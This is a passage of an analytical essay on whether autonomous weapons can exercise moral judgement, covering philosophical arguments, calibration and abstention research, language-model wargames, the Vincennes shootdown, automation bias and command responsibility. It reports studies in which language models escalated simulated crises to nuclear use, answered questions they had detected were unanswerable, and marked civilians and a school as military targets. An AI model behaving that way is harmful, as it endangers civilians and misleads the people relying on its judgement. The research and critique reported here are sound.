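Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that computers' reckoning doesn't amount to judgement. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the ideas in his 2019 book, he uses "reckoning" for the calculation at which computers excel, including both modern deep learning and older programs that follow written rules. The book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, defines judgement as dispassionate thought that rests on ethical commitment and leads to responsible action.

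For Smith, the difference is that someone with judgement can tell the world apart from their own picture of it, and cares when the two disagree. Smith follows the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote that computers "don't give a damn". A drone that labels a tractor as a tank can compare that label with other data, but it doesn't care whether a farmer is sitting there.

Petrov is close to an ideal example of judgement. He treated the display as a claim about the world that might be false, and he took responsibility for saying so. Scharre's team likewise saw a child whom adults had sent into danger, although the law allowed them to classify the child as a target. The case of the soldier in the trench gives Smith less support. If a drone recognised surrenders more reliably than tired infantrymen do, the man with the broken arm would have little reason to mind that the drone was only reckoning,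 not judging.

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised. She argues that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence but doesn't clearly settle when and how people should deploy AI. Few soldiers under shellfire show dispassionate, committed thought, and a fuze isn't required to care about the truth. Smith's account needs a further premise about which military tasks require judgement in his sense. Finding a radar in an empty desert probably doesn't require it, but deciding what to do about the girl probably does.

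Smith also wrote his book before general-purpose language models became common. These models can often explain why a category doesn't fit a case. This ability weakens any claim about what software can't produce, but it weakens Smith's main claim less, because a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the model cares about anything.

### Whether moral judgement can be written as a code

Many objections to autonomous weapons would disappear if the weapons worked better. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections that would survive any improvement. One is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a code. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a philosophy blog's critique of the paper, sets the argument out as follows:

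1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons can't exercise moral judgement.

A further premise, that decisions to kill in war require moral judgement, turns this into an objection to using the weapons.

Purves and his co-authors draw on John McDowell to support the claim that moral judgement isn't codifiable. McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a set of moral rules is, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles at all. Someone can accept that moral judgement isn't codifiable and still keep moral rules. Purves and his co-authors also cite Mill, who thought that every rule of conduct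 needs exceptions, and recent defenders of rule-based ethics who say that applying a rule takes sensitivity and imagination.

A rule that allows attacks on anyone taking part in hostilities would wrongly allow an attack on the girl, so a programmer adds an exception for children. If a fifteen-year-old boy then aims a rifle at a wounded soldier, the programmer needs an exception to that exception. McDowell claims that the list of exceptions would never be complete.

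But a weapon doesn't need a complete moral code. If the brigade sends its drones only against radars in empty desert, a short list of rules may cover nearly everything they meet, and they can hold fire whenever no rule applies. Programmers could even have reproduced Petrov's answer with a rule that treated any attack by fewer than 100 missiles as a probable fault. They would have had to think of that rule beforehand, though, while Petrov could work out during the alarm that an attack with only five missiles made no sense.

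The premise that a machine needs a code of written principles is weaker. It fits Arkin's ethical governor, which checks a list of prohibitions, but engineers don't write out principles for a learned system. They train it on examples until its answers match them. Philosophical Disquisitions makes this objection and adds that a computer might one day imitate a human brain without anyone having to state the brain's principles.

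The argument by Purves and his co-authors seems to fail as a proof about all possible machines. McDowell and Dancy argued against principles that a person could state and apply, and a trained network's millions of numbers aren't principles in that sense. Purves and his co-authors might answer that a network is still a list of instructions, only a very long one, but that changes the meaning of "code". If "code" covers any computation, the second premise has to mean that no computation could match moral judgement, and McDowell's and Dancy's arguments don't establish that.

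Learning from examples doesn't solve the practical problem. If the training images of surrender mostly show two raised arms, the software may have learned to look for two arms, and would then kill the man with the broken arm. Schieman argues that even following the laws of war is harder than it seems, because the rules are of many kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation. Whether the man is surrendering can depend on his gesture, his distance from the rifle and whether his comrades are still shooting. These difficulties are serious, but better training might overcome them.

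Purves and his co-authors say that their claims, if correct, hold "for future iterations of AI into perpetuity". Philosophical Disquisitions replies that claims about what AI can't do even in principle have often been disproved. The weapons that Purves and his co-authors had in mind couldn't play chess, diagnose an illness from symptoms or pass a Turing test. General-purpose models can now attempt all three, often successfully. This doesn't prove that they have moral judgement, but it is a reason to be careful about claiming that no future AI could have it.

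### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and his co-authors have a second argument that would apply even if a machine always chose the right target:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires a mental state, such as a belief combined with a desire, or an attitude of treating some fact as a reason.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such mental states.
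4. Therefore they can't kill for the right reasons, and there is a moral objection to letting them decide whom to kill.

In just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how war can be just, a state needs the right intention as well as a just cause to go to war. The first premise applies a similar requirement to each soldier's decisions in battle. Purves and his co-authors ask readers to imagine a sociopath who joins a just war, obeys every rule and kills many enemy soldiers, but doesn't care about the harm he does. They argue that anyone who feels uneasy about an army sending him to fight should feel the same about an autonomous weapon.

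They conclude that the lack of right reasons counts strongly against using such a weapon, but that making far fewer mistakes than soldiers do could outweigh this objection. They accept, for example, that a landmine able to tell combatants from civilians would in that respect be morally better than an ordinary one.

Some critics reject the requirement to act for the right reasons. The law doesn't impose it, since a guard who treats prisoners well only because he fears a court martial has still obeyed the Geneva Conventions. Dombrovszki (2021) argues in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the requirement would also count against driverless cars, because they too may have to make choices about life and death. Purves and his co-authors tried to limit the objection to settings where machines would make such choices. That excludes most driving, but a car whose brakes fail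 in front of a crowd is still a hard case for them.

Soldiers also act for bad reasons, including hatred, revenge and enjoyment. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that it is morally better to send weapons that can't act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably act for the right one. On this view, preferring human troops only for their reasons makes sense only if the troops are ideal. Purves and Jenkins have themselves conceded a similar point. With Skerker, they write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that the objection "cuts both ways" and that its success depends on why most soldiers actually kill.

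Others doubt that the weapon makes a decision at all. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the objections rest on an incoherent assumption. One argument for this is that if the drone is only a tool, the commander who sent it decided to kill and can have had excellent reasons, but if the drone really decides, it is harder to insist that it has nothing resembling a reason. Purves and his co-authors would answer that a weapon can choose between targets without having attitudes to anything, much as a lottery machine chooses a winner. But a drone, unlike a lottery machine, responds to facts about the things it chooses between.

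Scharre's team held fire for the right reason, but the girl would have been equally safe from a drone with an exclusion for children, which would have had no reason of its own. The soldier in the trench also has a much stronger interest in staying alive than in why his enemy spares him. The argument is right to the extent that a team which cares about children might spare one in a situation that no exclusion covers. But that makes right reasons valuable mainly because they lead to better decisions, which isn't what Purves and his co-authors set out to show. Their argument has little bearing on Petrov, whose stated reasons were mostly about whether the evidence was good.

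### If the machine decides as well as a person

The functional reply to all these arguments is that an army should compare the decisions humans and machines make and ignore what goes on inside either. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* attributes a version of this reply to Arkin, who asks whether a machine performs better than the average human soldier. He bases his low estimate of the average soldier's performance mainly on an Army medical survey of American troops in Iraq.

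Philosophical Disquisitions separates three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake gets the facts wrong, a practical one carries out a sound decision badly, and a moral one rests on a bad moral judgement. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement picks a morally wrong target 20% of the time because the facts are hard to see, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the machine would pick 15 fewer wrong targets. It is hard to explain to the people the machine would spare why the army should send the soldier. Purves and his co-authors concede that this argument has some force.

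An army that could send its best-trained crew should compare a machine with that crew rather than with the average soldier. The comparison should assume that the crew has the same cameras and software, because the alternative to a machine is rarely a person without such aids.

An overall error rate can also hide where the mistakes fall. Suppose 990 of 1,000 decisions are ordinary and ten don't fit the machine's categories.

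| Decisions | Person's mistakes | Machine's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 990 ordinary ones | 49.5 (5%) | 9.9 (1%) |
| 10 that fit no category | 2 (20%) | 10 (100%) |
| All 1,000 | 51.5 | 19.9 |

The machine makes fewer than half as many mistakes as a person, but it gets all ten unusual cases wrong. If it could pass those cases to a person, the total would fall to 11.9 mistakes, but it cannot recognise them. And if one of the ten is a warning of nuclear attack, counting mistakes is the wrong way to choose between the machine and a person.

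The functional reply is strongest for surrender. Testers can stage thousands of surrenders, including hard cases such as people who cannot raise their broken arms, and there is usually a right answer to compare with the machine's. A drone also has no life to protect, so it can wait and look again where a frightened soldier might shoot. Waiting often risks only the drone, though it may endanger troops nearby.

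In the case of the girl, testers would first have to agree on the right answer. If they marked the machine only on whether its targets were lawful, shooting her would count as a success. To mark it as a mistake, they would have to make the moral judgement themselves. The comparison therefore depends on people's values before the machine does anything, though this doesn't refute the functional reply.

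The kind of judgement Petrov made can't be tested, because there are too few real nuclear alarms on which to compare officers with computers, and simulated alarms include only the faults that someone has imagined. His one good decision also doesn't show how often people decide well. People remember him because he was right, and he said himself that he wasn't certain. The Patriot crew in 2003 also had only moments to decide whether to believe a display, and they wrongly believed it.

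### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns and Peter Asaro raised an objection that would hold even if a machine's judgement were perfect. Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the law and save lives on average. He argued that a person has to make that decision and bear the moral burden of each death. A machine that kills by matching data against a profile treats people as targets and leaves them nobody to appeal to for mercy.

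Asaro, a philosopher, argued in 2012 that killing someone is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether to do it. He compared this with a criminal trial. A computer that always reached the correct verdict would still not give the defendant a trial, because being judged by other people is part of what a trial is.

Heyns and Asaro base their arguments on what people owe to the person who dies. Unlike Smith's argument and the codification argument, theirs don't depend on finding fault with the machine's answers. They also differ from the right-reasons argument, which is about the state of mind of whoever kills.

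An obvious reply is that the same objection applies to ordinary weapons. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away doesn't consider the life of each man in it, and the men can't appeal to the gunner. MacIntosh, who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, describes them as a kind of "fire-and-forget" weapon, a class that armies have long used. If dignity requires a person to consider each death, much of modern war violates it. A defender of Heyns could accept that and condemn artillery as well, but few governments would agree.

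Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, gives a more careful version of the objection, based on respect for the enemy's humanity. He admits that its strongest form depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the weapon is only a means by which the people who sent it kill, the objection depends on conventions about what counts as disrespect. Such conventions still matter, since many people would think it worse to throw a dead soldier into a rubbish skip than to leave him where he fell, though he can't feel either. But they can change, and this form of the objection may weaken as people get used to the weapons.

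Skerker and colleagues attribute the disrespect to the breach of a "martial contract" between soldiers. On their account, soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can reason morally and understand the value of a human life. A soldier can't transfer the resulting permission to a machine that can do neither, so a commander who sends one breaks the contract. This explains why a robot might differ from a shell, which doesn't choose its targets. The account is weakest on the contract's terms, because soldiers never negotiated them and many, if asked, might prefer an opponent that makes fewer mistakes. Skerker and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether the breach outweighs any lives saved.

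*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) holds that arguments from dignity rest on "rather dubious premises", and that people who want governments to give up a potentially transformative technology must meet a high standard of proof. That seems a fair reply to anyone who would ban autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity alone, but less fair to those who treat dignity as one consideration among several, since nobody has proved that saving lives is all that matters either.

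Heyns's argument best fits the soldier in the trench, because he is literally appealing for mercy. But if the drone always recognises a surrender, he is spared. The argument then applies only to his comrades who keep fighting, and they would be in much the same position under artillery fire. In the girl's case, the argument explains why a correct legal classification wouldn't be enough to justify killing her, but most people would object just as strongly if a human sniper had shot her.

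Petrov's case shows most clearly how the dignity argument differs from the others. Suppose the warning had been true and a computer had launched a retaliatory strike without consulting anyone. The computer would have classified the attack correctly, so an objection based on error would fail. Heyns's objection would remain, because millions of people would have died without any person deciding at that moment that they should. But if Soviet leaders had launched the missiles themselves, they wouldn't have considered those people one by one either.

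The argument gives some support to the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But the ban wouldn't cover the brigade's drones, because their target profile describes a tank, even though the soldiers inside would die without anyone having considered them individually.

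## Evidence on how machines and people decide under uncertainty

The argument that an army should send whichever decides better, a machine or a person, depends on measuring how well each decides whether to fire. Much of the available research instead tests image software for cars and robots, language models that answer questions or play wargames, and members of the public doing identification tasks. These studies are still useful if the reader keeps track of which part of a decision to fire each one tested.

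### Confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions

The brigade can rely on the scores from its drones' classifier only if they match the true probability of a target. Engineers call such a classifier calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection across different settings, reports that calibration often fails when the setting changes. The software may give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones, and the problem can be worse for some types and sizes of object.

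Suppose the commander considers a wrong attack ten times as bad as a correct one is good, which puts the threshold for attacking at about a 91% chance of a target. In the desert where engineers calibrated the drones, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a 95% chance, so attacking has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, counting a correct attack as 1. If the same score in fog corresponds to only a 70% chance, the drones still fire because the score is unchanged, but the expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3.

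*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a neural network that uses camera images to predict whether a machine is heading for an unsafe state. The network was scored by how often it would rank a randomly chosen unsafe case above a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.944 in familiar conditions but only 0.676 to 0.774 in four altered ones, and did worst in darkness. Its longest-range predictions in the dark scored 0.547, barely better than guessing.

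The network's confidence was also nearly useless as a sign that conditions had changed. Three measures based on its predictions averaged no more than 0.543 at telling altered images from familiar ones. For a weapon, this is arguably worse than the loss of accuracy, because a commander's order to hold fire in unfamiliar conditions does nothing if the drones can't recognise those conditions. Adding a separate signal for unusual images gave better results, which suggests that a weapon needs such a check in addition to its classifier's score.

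Changed conditions seem to cause object detectors to miss objects more than to report objects that aren't there. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws this conclusion from two earlier studies. In one, a detector trained on one collection of road images and tested on another mostly erred by missing objects. In the other, recalibration made a detector's confidence on foggy streets more accurate, but fog still made it worse at locating objects.

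If a drone overlooks a tank, the tank escapes, which is the error a cautious commander prefers. Overlooking people is much worse, because an instruction to abort when more than five people are within 100 metres of a tank protects them only if the drone detects them. A drone that misses more tanks and more people in fog would attack fewer tanks, but it would also fail more often to abort when it should.

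Engineers can reduce these problems. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a new calibration method beat the alternatives on driving data, both in normal conditions and with ten kinds of camera and laser-scanner corruption, each at three levels of severity. Larger models trained on more data also tend to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar images, according to earlier work summarised in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). But beating other methods doesn't show that the remaining error is small enough for a weapon, and an enemy may use camouflage unlike any of the ten corruptions tested.

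A reviewer who reads that a classifier is "well calibrated" should ask what kind of data it was tested on. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that most researchers had long tested new calibration methods on data like the training data.

### Declining to decide

A drone that can't tell what it is looking at should hold fire or ask an operator. Several recent studies have tested whether language models stop when they should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) gave models questions that nobody could answer as posed, for instance because a necessary fact was missing. Even the best models struggled to decline, and larger models were no better at it. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at declining, though it made their other answers more accurate.

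*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often show signs, partway through their reasoning, that they have detected that a question has no answer, but then answer it anyway. Testers of an autonomous weapon therefore need to check that an internal warning stops the attack, not only that the system produces one.

Developers can train a model to abstain, but they must keep it from abstaining every time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a method for training models to reply "I don't know" and reports a test of it on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, 44.7% of them unanswerable. A model that always gave this reply would be right on all the unanswerable prompts but would answer none of the others.

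Imperfect abstention may also help less than expected. In the earlier example, a machine made 19.9 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, including one on each of the ten cases that fit none of its categories. Suppose it now refers five of those ten cases to a person, along with 5% of the 990 ordinary cases. The person is better at the unusual cases, which prevents four mistakes, but worse at the ordinary ones, which adds about two. The total falls only to 17.9, and the person has to review about 55 cases.

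Target classifiers don't answer written questions, so these models' failure rates shouldn't be applied to drones. But the results are evidence against the idea that a more capable system will automatically be better at stopping when it should.

### Language models in crises and targeting tests

A language model in a wargame reads a description of a crisis and chooses a policy, while a weapon's target classifier sorts sensor readings into categories. Wargames with language models are therefore evidence about software that advises commanders or drafts plans, and they provide almost no evidence about whether a drone can distinguish a tank from a civilian vehicle.

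*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two early studies of language models in simulated conflicts, both published in 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, then ran 21 longer games, with 329 turns in all, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match, from a list of options running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and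 the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

Deadlines seemed to greatly change how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concludes that anyone evaluating a model's safety should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent. This is good advice for an army that wants a language model to help plan strikes, since a model that seems restrained in a trial without time pressure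 might recommend something very different when a tank column is ten minutes away.

The numbers deserve less weight. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change, as Payne acknowledges. The prompts also encouraged boldness by giving one side a risk-tolerant leader and, in some cases, telling the model that its opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so the results can't show whether human leaders would have been more careful. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

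Other researchers have tested models on targeting itself. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) sets out a benchmark for whether models follow the legal rules on what to target and how much civilian harm they tolerate. These are worth measuring separately because a model could never target a civilian object and still accept far too many civilian deaths around a lawful target.

Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI systems, published a more concrete test in November 2026. It asked models from eight companies to mark military targets in satellite and drone images. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that the models regularly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. One set of satellite images showed a school in Minab, Iran, which an American strike hit in February 2026. International Business Times UK's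 *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that the images, from 2024 and 2025, showed the wall that had separated the school from a military compound for years.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 22 of 32 trials, while OpenAI's models never marked it when given the same plain request, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. In a separate simulation with drone images, Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults and two small children, and declined to continue only after simulated explosives had hit them.

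All 32 trials concerned one building, so they show how a model treats that building rather than how often it would mark schools in general. The press accounts give no score for human analysts working from the same images. Anthropic replied that its rules prohibit the uses Vals simulated, and that the test measured image recognition rather than Claude's part in any real operation. It repeated its view that today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the results support that view.

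Vals tested commercial models, which are too slow and need too much computing power for most drones to use in flight. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that Vals saw a more immediate risk in using such models to label combat videos in bulk to train targeting software. A drone's small classifier could then learn the larger model's mistakes, and tests scored against the same labels would not reveal them.

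### What the crew of the Vincennes saw and reported

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, and his superiors' comments.

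Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. The ship's recordings showed that the plane was climbing and flying far slower than the 450 knots the crew had estimated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. The plane was also answering the ship's IFF challenge with a civilian code.

The captain, Will Rogers, heard instead that the track was an F-14 fighter. The crew had labelled it that way after an operator briefly picked up a military IFF code and linked it to the airliner. The inquiry thought the code probably came from an Iranian military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, because the operator's equipment was still set to listen there. As the airliner came nearer, a sailor reported that it was descending and gaining speed.

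Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He told his superior that he intended to engage an Iranian F-14, and the superior agreed, provided he warned it first. The crew broadcast warnings and got no answer. Rogers let the aircraft come closer than he had first planned, then ordered two missiles fired, which destroyed it about nine miles from the ship.

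The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes Fogarty's conclusion that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Once the sailors believed they were tracking a fighter, they seem to have fitted later readings to that belief. Rogers did have other reasons for concern, since the aircraft had left an airport that the Iranian military also used, was approaching during a battle and hadn't answered the warnings. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci replied that no single error had been crucial. Together, though, the errors led Rogers to believe that a climbing airliner was a diving fighter.

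"Human error" is a fair but incomplete description of this. Aegis had the right altitude, but the large screens in front of Rogers wouldn't have shown altitude or speed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*. He depended on sailors to read the figures from smaller displays and tell him. The inquiry recommended better displays and training, and Carlucci announced changes to the displays and the selection of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

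A program that fired only at descending aircraft would not have shot down Flight 655, but someone would have had to write that condition beforehand, and a real attacker could defeat it by climbing. Using software to check people's reports is more practical. When a sailor called the aircraft "descending", a computer with the correct track could have flagged the contradiction at once.

### Automation bias

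The Patriot crew in 2003 trusted an incorrect display, while the Vincennes crew misreported what a correct display showed. Advice to trust the machine more would have helped the Vincennes crew but harmed the Patriot crew, so an army needs to know when people rely on machines too much and when they rely on them too little.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting with a human or an AI decision aid, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less competent. Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient pattern afterwards.

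People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the aid's competence was described also made a difference.

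If soldiers behave the same way, a one-day introduction to AI might turn operators who distrust a targeting system into operators who trust it too much. The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers didn't control how much participants knew about AI. The participants were also members of the public who were not under fire. Trained crews might do better because they know the system's faults, or worse because they have seen it work many times.

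In a 1999 laboratory study of over-reliance on automation, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse on the monitoring part of the task. They missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

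Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) found similar problems outside the laboratory. Their Georgetown University report, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, covers Tesla's driver-assistance system, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence. It concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, but that training, design and procedures can reduce it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risk of military AI comes from people over-relying on machines rather than from the technology. The Vincennes is a counterexample, since closer attention to the machine's data might have saved the airliner. The calibration studies also show that the technology can fail badly on its own.

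### How the errors differ

These studies allow a comparison of how machines and people go wrong, but none supports a statement such as "machines make half as many mistakes as people". One measured how well a network ranks safe and unsafe cases, another how often models decline questions, and a third how members of the public respond to advice.

| | Image software | People |
|---|---|---|
| What brings on errors | Darkness, fog, objects missing from the training data | Stress, expectation, shortage of time |
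| How an error spreads | Every copy of the software can make it | One person's report persuades the others |
| What the error looks like | A score that may be as high as usual | A report that may sound as sure as a correct one |
| What might catch it | A separate check for unfamiliar conditions | Recorded sensor data, or a colleague with independent information |

The second row matters most for deciding how many people should check an attack. The superior who agreed to Rogers's plan had been told that the aircraft was an F-14, so his agreement confirmed very little. An operator who checks a drone's choice using only the drone's own label, without a picture, also confirms very little.

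### Human approval when time is short

Requiring a person to approve each attack reduces errors only to the extent that the person notices them. In the earlier example of a road where 2% of vehicles were targets, the classifier flagged 190 targets and 98 other vehicles. Suppose an operator reviews every flag and wrongly rejects 5% of the real targets. The figures for how many of the classifier's mistakes the operator catches are invented to show how they affect the result.

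| Review | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| Unhurried, catching 80% of the mistakes | about 180 | about 20 | 10% |
| Hurried, catching 20% of the mistakes | about 180 | about 78 | 30% |
| Hurried, with twice as many false alarms to review | about 180 | about 157 | 46% |

The hurried review still helps a little, but the last row shows how it can do harm. If engineers lower the firing threshold because they expect a person to check, and false alarms double, there are more wrong attacks than with the old threshold and no review. An army that adds an approval step should therefore keep the classifier as strict as if nobody were checking, at least until it has measured how many mistakes its operators catch at combat speed.

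If the drone holds fire unless an operator approves in time, an overloaded operator lets tanks escape but doesn't cause wrong attacks by failing to answer. This default no longer protects against wrong attacks if the operator starts approving everything to keep up.

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once and planners can prepare targets in advance. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind AI-supported targeting may be unable to keep up. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, but an army could easily test it by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many its officers catch at different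 speeds.

### The missing combat records

None of these studies uses records of autonomous weapons attacking real targets. For the reported cases in Libya and Ukraine, outsiders can't establish which attacks were autonomous, so they can't calculate an error rate.

The Minab strike can't yet provide sound evidence about the errors of software or people either, because no official account has explained what failed. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but that is a conclusion about legality.

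A useful record of autonomous engagements would include the objects a weapon examined but did not attack as well as those it attacked, because nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from the attacks alone. It would also need the weather, the software version, the confidence scores and what investigators later found on the ground. If a person approved the attack, the record should show what that person saw and for how long.

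Some of this would be hard to collect, since an exploding drone destroys its memory and soldiers can't always inspect a wreck behind enemy lines. Armed forces would also have good reasons to keep parts of it secret. But a drone with a working link can transmit its images before impact, and inspectors with security clearance could publish error rates without revealing how the software works. Ships have kept such records for decades, and investigators could tell that Flight 655 had been climbing because Aegis had stored its track.

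## Whether a machine can hold a place in the chain of command

After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, investigators could study the ship's records and ask the captain why he had fired. An autonomous weapon may leave equally good records, but an inquiry cannot question or discipline it. Someone else has to answer for what it did, and who that is depends partly on whether the weapon held any authority of its own.

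American policy implies that a machine holds no place in the chain of command. In NSPM-11, the White House defines the chain as "the properly designated succession of individuals through which authority, direction, and control is exercised". The memorandum doesn't define "individuals", but American courts usually take the word to mean human beings. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on that meaning when it refused to let a computer scientist list his AI system as the inventor on a patent. Even the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent reports should start operating by October 2027, will be a four-star headquarters with a human commander.

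According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI. But its sentence saying that commanders "remain responsible and accountable" is about free speech, surveillance and privacy, and doesn't mention people killed in an attack. The definition also can't show whether a machine could do an officer's job.

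### What holding authority involves

A lieutenant leading a platoon has to receive and interpret orders, delegate tasks, refuse unlawful orders and answer for the results. The brigade's drones can do some of these things.

Autonomous weapons can receive orders. A drone checks a cryptographic key, then loads a boundary, a deadline and a target profile. But the key shows only that the sender has it, so an enemy who steals it can give orders too, including ones that a lieutenant might notice make no sense.

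Interpreting orders is harder. Armies tell subordinates the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for, so that they can adapt when the plan fails. In the earlier bridge case, a lieutenant who knew that the aim was to save the infantry company would have seen that the withdrawal removed the reason for the attack. The drones had only a description of a tank. A language model given the intent in words might reach the lieutenant's conclusion if it heard about the withdrawal. But the more the software interprets its orders, the less the commander can predict what it will do, and a commander needs to predict that to judge an attack before launch.

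When a lieutenant delegates a task to a sergeant, the sergeant becomes answerable for doing it and the lieutenant still has to supervise. A lead drone can divide targets among a swarm, but this makes no one else answerable for the attack.

Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Arkin's ethical governor could also block an attack, but two authorised people could change its constraints. The memorandum NSPM-11 calls for AI that is "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". This is sensible for a weapon, but a soldier's refusal protects prisoners partly because a superior can't switch it off. The memorandum also requires AI to operate lawfully, so engineers may still build in refusals.

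Machines most clearly fall short of a commander's role in that they can't be held responsible for the result. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law states that authority is always coupled with responsibility in humanitarian law. Commanders must teach their forces the law, prevent breaches and, where necessary, punish them. Investigators can read a drone's log and engineers can retrain its software, but a court martial can't demote the drone, and the drone can't regret what it did. Better software might interpret orders as well as a lieutenant does, but a court still couldn't try it.

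### Instrument, agent or subordinate

People describe autonomous weapons in three ways, and each puts responsibility in a different place.

| Description | What the person in charge decides | Who answers if civilians die |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | To use the weapon on this occasion | The user, or the maker if the weapon was faulty |
| Agent within delegated bounds | The task and its bounds, leaving some choices to the software | Whoever set the bounds, for what they should have foreseen, or the developers and testers if the weapon broke the bounds |
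| Subordinate | The order, leaving the subordinate to judge how to carry it out | The subordinate, and also a superior who failed to prevent or punish a crime |

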